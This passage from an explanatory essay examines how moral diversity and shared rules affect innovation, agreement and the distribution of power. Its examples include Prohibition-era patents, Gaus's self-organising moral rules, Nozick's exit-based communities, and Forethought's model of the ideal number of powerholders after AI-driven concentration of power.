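America's prohibition of alcohol is closer to the town's situation, because a single moral rule forbade something that many people had been doing. Posch and colleagues cite Michael Andrews (2023), who studied how patenting changed when states closed the saloons. He compared counties that had allowed alcohol before their state banned it with counties that were already dry. After the ban, the formerly wet counties had 8 to 18 per cent fewer patents a year relative to the dry ones. The gap narrowed after the first three years.

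Andrews attributes the fall to the loss of places where people talked informally. The effect was smaller for women, who seldom went to saloons. This supports his explanation over the alternative that prohibition damaged the whole economy of the wet counties. Some economic damage may still have contributed, for instance where breweries had employed inventive people.

This is evidence that a firm moral rule can reduce innovation, at least for a while. It does not show that moral uniformity did so, because state governments imposed the ban on counties whose residents had chosen to allow alcohol, and many of those residents still disagreed with it. They lost a place to meet, and the recovery suggests that they found others. A town that thought drinking wrong might therefore avoid much of the loss by opening coffee houses, but that would not help if the town forbade strangers to meet at all.

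### Varied skills in a simulated firm

Computer models can separate the effects of different kinds of diversity, but only the kinds their designers include. *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (Artis, Akarca and Achterberg, 2026) simulates firms of six workers. The possible skills lie on a circle. Each worker has a central skill and a breadth, which determines how far their abilities spread from that skill. A task is a pattern of demand for skills, with one to four peaks on the circle. A firm is more productive when its workers' combined output matches that demand more closely.

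A program adjusted the workers' skills to suit each task, with a penalty for moving their central skills away from a common starting point. The workers stayed nearly alike when the penalty was high and could specialise when it was low. Artis and colleagues tried a range of penalties on 50 random tasks. The rank correlation between heterogeneity and productivity, which is 1 if the two always rise together, was positive for every task and averaged 0.82. The rank correlation between specialisation and productivity averaged 0.76.

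The method makes a result like this almost inevitable. If a program searches well for the best match to demand, loosening a restriction on its search can't lead to a worse match. Since the restriction was on variety, variety and productivity were bound to rise together in most cases. The simulation illustrates the division of labour well, but it is weak evidence that real firms should hire more varied people.

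The simulation contains no moral diversity either. Its workers differ only in skill, so none of them can refuse an order, cheat a colleague or think a customer's request is wrong. In a real workshop where all six people could only bake, nobody could mend the roof, even if they disagreed about every moral question.

Another of the paper's simulations may be more relevant to shared morality. Artis and colleagues gave a firm two workers and made communication between them harder the more their skills differed. As this difficulty increased, the most productive pair became less specialised, until both workers were generalists and the gains from specialising were lost. Shared moral rules might reduce a similar difficulty between real people. A builder who can trust a stranger's promise can leave the ironwork to a smith he hardly knows, while one who can't may have to learn it himself. Moral uniformity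 could then increase the variety of skills in a town, the reverse of what the complaint predicts. The simulation doesn't test this, because the difficulty in its model has nothing to do with trust.

### Measuring the effect of moral diversity

A better study would vary people's moral views while keeping their skills the same. Researchers have already tried to separate other kinds of diversity in this way. The Max Planck Institute's *Disambiguating Effects of Knowledge versus Demographic "Diversity" in the Innovation Process* (2022) describes a field experiment with 834 adults, presented by Nilam Kaushik, on the separate effects of differences in knowledge and differences in gender, race and age. An experiment on moral diversity could have five steps:

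1. Test each volunteer's skills and ask for their judgments on moral cases, such as whether a doctor may tell a comforting lie or a clerk may reveal a secret that hides a fraud.
2. Sort the volunteers into groups with similar moral judgments. Randomly assign half of each group to like-minded teams and the other half to teams that mix all the groups, keeping the teams similar in skill, age, sex and ethnicity.
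3. Randomly give half the teams of each kind a strict code, under which nobody may try anything that a teammate considers too risky. Give the rest only a ban on cheating and threats.
4. Have every team spend several months on the same practical problem, such as designing a more efficient stove. Measure the results in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's moral views.
5. Ask about the moral cases again at the end.

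The second step puts the same kinds of people in both sorts of team. If researchers compared existing teams instead, the mixed ones might contain more open-minded people, who could be better at designing stoves for other reasons. The last step would show whether living under a strict code makes people think more alike, or only makes them act alike.

The rules and the mixture of views could each affect output, and each could change the other's effect. The table gives invented average scores for two possible outcomes.

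| Type of team | Outcome 1: few rules | Outcome 1: strict code | Outcome 2: few rules | Outcome 2: strict code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 60 | 56 | 60 | 56 |
| Morally mixed | 66 | 56 | 52 | 62 |

In the first outcome, mixed teams do 6 points better than like-minded ones with few rules, but a strict code removes their advantage. That would support the complaint about the town. In the second, mixed teams do 8 points worse with few rules and 6 points better with a strict code, which would suggest that morally divided people need firm rules to benefit from their differences. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a study that varies both the rules and the mixture of people.

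The experiment could also test one part of moral progress. The researchers could defend one of the code's rules with a false factual claim, much as the masters claimed that servants' children couldn't learn to read, and see which teams noticed that their own records refuted it. This would measure how quickly people correct a factual mistake behind a rule, but not whether their values improve.

Such an experiment would have to be very large. If the effect of moral diversity were about as big as the largest average effect in Wallrich and colleagues' meta-analysis, mixed and like-minded teams would differ by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Researchers would need roughly 780 teams to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. To detect a difference of that size between the effects of diversity under the two sets of rules, they would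 need about 3,100 teams, or more than 12,000 people in teams of four. With 92 groups, the 1999 study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.29 or more.

Researchers would learn more about teams than about communities from even a very large experiment, because volunteers go home and can complain about the code to people who don't live under it. To study a whole town, researchers could look for a moral rule that reached some places earlier than others, as prohibition did, and survey people's moral judgments before and after it arrived. The surveys would probably have to continue for decades, because adults who remember life before the rule can keep arguing against it, while their grandchildren may never have heard those arguments.

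## How people who disagree can share rules, and how much diversity is best

Arguments against a rule are more likely to survive if people can follow the rule without thinking it is the best one. Alf and Betty do this in the Reconciliation Game, but they have only each other to consider. In a town, whether it is worth accepting a rule you don't think is best depends on what thousands of other people do. In *Self-organizing moral systems*, Gaus (2018) asks how such people could arrive at a common rule by reacting to one another, without anybody planning it.

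### How a rule spreads

Social contract theorists usually assume that everyone wants to agree. Rawls, for example, includes in his imagined agreement only people who will keep to fair terms if others do. Gaus objects that people disagree about how much agreement matters. One resident may value sharing a rule above almost anything else, while her neighbour thinks it cowardly to give up a principle for the sake of peace. According to the PPE Society's *Jerry Gaus*, people also differ about whom they want to share rules with. Gaus therefore lets each person decide both matters from their own moral perspective, act on those decisions, and respond to what others do. The Niskanen Center's *Can open societies survive?* contrasts this continuing interaction with a single collective choice.

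The process depends on increasing returns, meaning that each person who adopts a rule makes it more attractive to the next. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 residents of a town disagree about whether promises made under pressure are binding. Under rule A they are, and under rule B they aren't. Each resident thinks one rule is better than the other by some number of points, which is their gap. Each also values following the same rule as others, and gets 10 points multiplied by the share of the town that follows the same rule as they do. The 10 is the weight they give to sharing a rule.

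A supporter of B with a gap of 3 will switch to A only if A's lead in followers is worth more than 3 points. That requires a lead of more than 30 percentage points, so more than 65 per cent of the town must already follow A. In general, a supporter of B switches once the share following A exceeds this level:

½ × (1 + gap ÷ weight)

Someone whose gap is as large as the weight never switches, however many others do. Suppose 60 residents start with rule A and 40 with rule B. In each round, everyone sees how many people follow each rule and chooses again.

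| Gaps among the 40 supporters of B | Residents following A, round by round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All have a gap of 3 | 60, 60 | The town stays divided |
| Ten each have gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 60, 70, 80, 100 | Everyone follows A |
| Ten each have gaps of 6, 7, 9 and 10 | 60, 60 | The town stays divided |

The average gap is 3 in the first two towns, but only the more varied one agrees on a rule. The ten people with a gap of 1 switch first, which gives A enough followers to attract those with a gap of 2, and then everyone else follows. The last to switch include people who dislike A more than anybody in the first town does. More diversity can make agreement easier in this way, and Gaus found that it sometimes does. The 40 still think B is better, so the town has a common rule without becoming a moral monoculture.

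Polarisation blocks the process because nobody is close enough to the other side to switch first. B's supporters in the third town are as varied as those in the second, but even the most moderate of them would switch only if more than 80 per cent of the town followed A. Gaus accepts that deep polarisation does this, but points out that people can be polarised about some matters and not others. Democrats and Republicans share many rules about property and bodily safety, and his own neighbourhood, with about as many hybrid cars as pickup trucks, maintained an active residents' organisation.

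Variety can also prevent agreement. If all 40 supporters of B had a gap of 1, they would all switch at once. If 36 of them had no gap and four had a gap of 10, the average would be the same, but the four would never switch. A small change in people's gaps can also alter the outcome. If the ten most moderate people in the second town had a gap of 3, nobody would switch. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the same effect in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100 people who all join a riot. If one of them were slightly less willing to join, only one person would riot.

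Stubborn people have less power in this town than in Alf and Betty's game. The 60 supporters of A have no reason to join 40 people who refuse to switch, because they have more company if they stay with A.

### What the model leaves out

The rule that wins may not be the better one. *What Might Democratic Self-Governance in a Complex Social World Look Like?* (Gaus 2019) gives the example of clocks. Some fifteenth-century clocks ran anticlockwise, including one in a cathedral in Florence, but once most people used the familiar twelve-hour face, everyone else had a reason to adopt it too. If the 60 supporters of A in the second town each thought it better by only 0.1 points, their preferences would add up to 6 points, against 120 for the supporters of B, and everybody would still end up following A.

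The losers may also be the people the rule hurts. If the 60 are masters and the 40 are servants, the same process could lead everyone to accept a rule that permits beatings. Gaus lets each person reject rules they find intolerable, but this protects a servant only if he can bear the consequences of rejecting the rule.

The scores are doubtful because a rule's effects depend on the other rules around it. Gaus gives the example of a ban on squatting, whose effects vary with zoning, family structure and a city's care for homeless people. A resident who compares A and B one rule at a time may therefore be scoring them for conditions that will no longer hold once other rules have changed. Gaus also concedes that the two-person game leaves out some strategies. Even when both players follow Alf's rule, Betty may keep trying to convert others to hers, which could upset the agreement.

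Real people also don't know exactly how many others follow a rule. If the residents of the second town believed that only half of them followed A, nobody would switch. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that traditional approaches to the evolution of morality leave out how people think. Their simulation of a prehistoric hunter-gatherer society uses AI language models to play people who perceive, remember, reason and decide. This adds psychological detail, but language models learn from human writing that already contains a great deal of morality, so they may be a poor guide to how people first arrived at it.

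### A few rules for everyone

If people can agree on some matters and not others, a community could limit its common rules to those on which they already agree. *Same duties, different motives* lists four principles that most moral traditions share:

- Don't harm other people or interfere with their bodies or property.
- Tell the truth, and keep promises and contracts.
- Don't cheat, and avoid at least some kinds of free-riding.
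- Help people in need, mainly within one's own group but also strangers in an emergency.

Versions of the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would like to be treated, appear in Judaism, Christianity, Islam, Hinduism, Buddhism, Jainism and Confucianism. Texts as far apart as the Egyptian Book of the Dead and the Icelandic Edda forbid violence and deceit. People can accept the same rule for different reasons, as in Locke's example of contracts. The philosopher Jacques Maritain said in 1947 that the thinkers advising on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed about the rights "on condition no one asks us why".

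This is better evidence that traditions use similar words than that they forbid the same acts. Nearly every code bans theft, but codes differ on what people can own, and some have allowed slavery. The article also cites agreement among philosophers, but this is partly due to selection, because few readers would take seriously a theory that recommended murder. The principles also don't cover suicide, euthanasia or abortion, where a common rule would be hardest to find.

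People whom others don't count as equals face the greatest danger. The article accepts that moral codes routinely endorsed the mistreatment of slaves, women, foreigners and infidels, so the agreement may cover only how people treat their peers. It calls this restriction too sweeping, since many older codes made no general exception for outsiders. But a slave can't rely on a principle of non-harm that his masters apply only to one another. The community could extend the principle to him, but it would then be imposing a rule the masters hadn't accepted.

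### When people disagree about harm

Even people who regard one another as equals may disagree about what harms them. Muldoon (2021), in *Explorando tradeoffs na acomodação da diversidade moral*, a Portuguese translation of a 2017 article, argues that in a morally diverse community this disagreement can cause the harm principle to reduce freedom, though liberals usually expect the principle to protect it. The harm principle lets a society restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others.

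He describes how French police, enforcing a law against full-body swimwear, made a Muslim woman on a beach take off some of her clothes. Lawmakers had seen such clothing as an attack on French ideals, but courts later struck down the law. Some feminists argue that pornography harms the social standing of all women, including those who have nothing to do with it. Both groups see harm to others, so each can invoke the harm principle without thinking that it is being intolerant.

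Restrictions could multiply quickly if every group in a town can veto whatever it considers harmful to bystanders. Suppose each group objects to eight out of 100 activities, and the groups' choices are unrelated. With one group, 92 activities remain; with ten groups, about 43; and with fifty, only one or two. The town's rule about risk multiplies vetoes in the same way.

Muldoon's alternative is to ban what nearly everyone recognises as harm and share out the other burdens. People would put up with some conduct they consider harmful in return for more freedom to live as they like. If each of the ten groups could ban only the activity it hated most, at least 90 activities would remain, and no group would have to tolerate more than seven that it considered harmful. Muldoon would probably prefer this approach, but he thinks a community could justify either one.

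He compares these procedures to two people sharing a basket of food, where one divides it in two and the other chooses a part. This is fair whoever divides, though the result may depend on who does, because the two people like different things. If the basket also contains peanuts, a person with a mild allergy might accept them in exchange for something better, but a person with a potentially fatal allergy would insist on removing them. The procedure that suits a community therefore depends on its members and on how badly they think others could harm them.

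The comparison also shows where sharing burdens is likely to fail. A resident who thinks abortion is the killing of a child won't accept a quieter street as compensation. Somebody also still has to decide which harms are obvious enough to ban outright. Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, argues that the principle is shorthand for a wider moral and political theory and does not itself explain people's rights and duties. If he is right, people with different theories can all endorse the principle without being any closer to agreement on what it forbids.

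Muldoon also discusses a proposal by Hun Chung and Brian Kogelmann to settle who decides instead of what is right. People who disagree about swimwear might agree that everyone may choose their own. But this works only if they recognise the same boundaries between one person's business and another's. Chung and Kogelmann find that no solution exists if people also disagree without limit about these boundaries.

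### Overlapping groups with their own rules

Groups could also have their own areas of authority. Muldoon points out that a city needs sewers to prevent epidemics, but sewers for scattered farms would be absurdly expensive. Farmers may also need guns that would be dangerous in a crowded street. Gaus therefore favours a "polycentric order", in which everyone shares some fundamental rules and smaller networks have their own as well. Drawing on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, he expects people to form such networks most readily with those who share a practical problem. In the town, doctors could decide when a comforting lie is acceptable, and clerks when to reveal a secret.

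Defenders of this arrangement have to say which rules belong at which level. In *Political Stability in the Open Society*, Vallier wants stable constitutional rules that protect the conditions for experiment, and more freedom to change the laws and institutions below them. The Centre for Independent Studies' *Drawing the Line* (2025) divides moral conflicts into five zones, including a threshold of harm, an area in which distinct communities can preserve their ethos, a private sphere with wide freedom, and a frontier that stays open to dispute.

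Because the groups overlap, a doctor who belongs to a strict chapel also works with people who don't. She can carry ideas between her chapel and her profession, as Gaus's intermediaries do, but their rules may conflict. If her profession permits a comforting lie and her chapel forbids it, she can obey both by telling the truth. But she can't obey both if her profession requires her to keep a diagnosis from a patient's family and her chapel requires her to answer the family's questions. With ten groups there are 45 pairs whose rules might conflict, so their members need some common way of settling disputes.

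A group can also harm its own members, and children are the clearest case because they didn't choose to join. In *Diversity Within the Bounds*, Macedo describes a division among liberal theorists. Some put toleration first, even for practices that look illiberal, while others want every child to learn to think critically and live freely. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, although state law required attendance until 16. The decision helped the Amish keep their way of life, but it may also have made leaving harder for some of those children, who would be looking for work outside with less schooling than their competitors.

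### Communities that people may leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people are too different for any one society to be best for all of them. He proposed a framework in which they could form whatever communities they liked, provided that they forced nobody to join or stay. A community could abolish private property or enforce a strict religious code, even though Nozick thought no state should do so. People could try several communities and leave those they disliked, so the better designs would survive without anybody having to identify them in advance.

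This allows more moral variety than a common core does, because communities can disagree about almost everything. But it protects a member only if she can leave without losing too much. Suppose a community's code makes a dissenter worse off by 5 units a year, and moving would mean giving up her house, her trade and most of her friends, a loss of 60 units. She would need 12 years elsewhere to make up for it. She might go if she were young, but would probably stay and obey if she were old. The community's leaders can therefore treat members badly as long as staying is no worse for them than leaving.

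Nozick recognised that children are a harder case. He thought they must somehow learn about other ways of life, but saw that their home community might want to keep this knowledge from them. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Muldoon's work objects more broadly that political experiments endanger many people who never had a chance to consent. For example, someone who knowingly takes a risk by joining a commune also exposes her children, who did not choose it.

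Free movement can also reduce diversity within each community. If supporters of rule A and rule B start out mixed across two towns and then move to live with people who agree with them, the country has as many supporters of each rule as before, but each town has supporters of only one. The economist Albert Hirschman warned in 1970 that an organisation may first lose its most demanding members, who are also the most likely to complain. Those who can't leave then have fewer allies.

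Nozick's framework needs a common core of rules too, since someone must stop communities from locking up members who want to leave. That core can be very small if it only protects adults' freedom to leave. If it must also guarantee children an education that makes leaving realistic, it will interfere with some communities' most cherished practices.

### How many powerholders would be best

These arrangements allow for moral diversity but don't determine how much of it is best. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to put a number on this for a scenario in which rapid progress in artificial intelligence has concentrated power, perhaps through a coup or because wealth has moved from workers to the owners of capital. It asks how many people should share that power to bring about a nearly ideal future, assuming that any two of them differ as much as two randomly chosen people do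 today.

The main model has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas", named after Buddhist figures who devote themselves to the good of others, want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings, which the model treats as the right goal. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or an untouched universe. "Easygoers" care mostly about our own galaxy. When the resources of space are auctioned, easygoers bid up prices nearby, and bodhisattvas and rivals divide the cheap, distant regions that contain most of the value. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal wealth, the world achieves B ÷ (B + R) of the possible value, which is zero if there are no bodhisattvas.

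Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The chance that a given powerholder is neither is 0.9998, so the chance that N of them include nobody of either type is 0.9998 multiplied by itself N times. If there is at least one of either type, bodhisattvas get half the distant resources on average, because the two types are equally common. The expected share of value is therefore:

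½ × (1 − 0.9998ᴺ)

This is about 9 per cent with 1,000 powerholders, 43 per cent with 10,000 and 50 per cent with 100,000. Beyond 100,000, adding powerholders makes an even split more reliable but doesn't raise the average.

Forethought then adds "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value of the future to zero. For example, they might start a wasteful race to seize space or threaten a physical catastrophe to extort concessions. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do this much damage, and guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million would be a destroyer. The last column below assumes one in 100,000.

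| Number of powerholders | Expected share of value without destroyers | With one destroyer per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | almost 0% |

At first, each extra person is more likely to be the bodhisattva the community lacks than to ruin everything. Once a bodhisattva is almost certain to be present, extra people mostly add danger. With these rates, the best number of people is about 15,000. Forethought's calculation, which averages over its range of guesses, gives around 10,000.

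Diversity could also help people pay for things that they all value slightly. Suppose each powerholder would get 1 unit of value from spending their money on a private project, and 0.001 units from each person's spending on a shared one. If 1,000 people agree to fund the shared project, each gets 1 unit, which only matches what they gave up. If 10,000 people agree, each gets 10 units. Forethought thinks that people may value spending on shared goods anywhere from a millionth as much as spending on their private projects to just as much, so having more powerholders could keep helping up to about a million.

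Forethought claims in a footnote that a larger group might instead split into factions. In its example, ten people from ten nations value national glory 80 per cent as much as their private projects, and a good they all share 11 per cent as much. They choose the shared good, which is worth 1.1 to each of them when they all fund it. With two people from each nation, the shared good would be worth 2.2 to each person and glory 1.6 by Forethought's own numbers, contrary to its claim that the pairs would prefer glory. But if the 20 people came from four nations, with five from each, glory would be worth 4 and the factions would win. So the outcome depends on how people are grouped as well as how many there are.

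Powerholders might also improve one another's values. A dictator surrounded by flatterers may never hear a serious objection, and Forethought expects most of this problem to disappear if there are 10 to 100 powerholders who talk to one another. A larger group is more likely to include someone who develops a rare but important moral idea, or who uses AI to search for the best version of every known set of values. Forethought thinks adding people could continue to bring this benefit until the group reaches about 10,000.

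From these considerations it derives a range of 10,000 to 1,000,000 powerholders, and it concludes that coups by small groups are a particularly important form of concentration to prevent. But it warns that the figures are very sensitive to guesses, such as the frequency of bodhisattvas, which it puts anywhere between one in four and one in a million. If bodhisattvas and their rivals were each one in four, ten powerholders would achieve almost the full 50 per cent. If each were one in a million, 10,000 powerholders would achieve only 1 per cent. Rivals could also be far more common than bodhisattvas. With one rival in every 100 people and one bodhisattva in every 10,000, the expected share would never rise above about 1 per cent.

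The range also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. Partly for these reasons, Forethought's best guess is that the ideal number is higher. A more basic limitation is that the model can only measure success against a correct set of values, so its percentages are no use to somebody who agrees with Strawson that there is no single truth about how to live.

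A group of 10,000 people may have fewer than 10,000 different outlooks. Forethought admits that the members of a small group that takes power would probably resemble one another. If the 10,000 consist of 100 factions, each with a single set of values, they offer only 100 chances of finding a bodhisattva, and the expected share falls from 43 per cent to about 1 per cent.

The powerholders also need some shared rules to benefit from their differences. The model assumes that they accept the auction's results, and the shared projects work only if people keep their agreements. Rules could also limit the danger from destroyers. Forethought suggests that the other powerholders might demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system. If such a rule stopped 99 out of 100 destroyers, the expected share with 100,000 powerholders would rise from 18 per cent to almost 50 per cent.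 A firm ban on a few catastrophic acts would then let a society safely include many more kinds of people.
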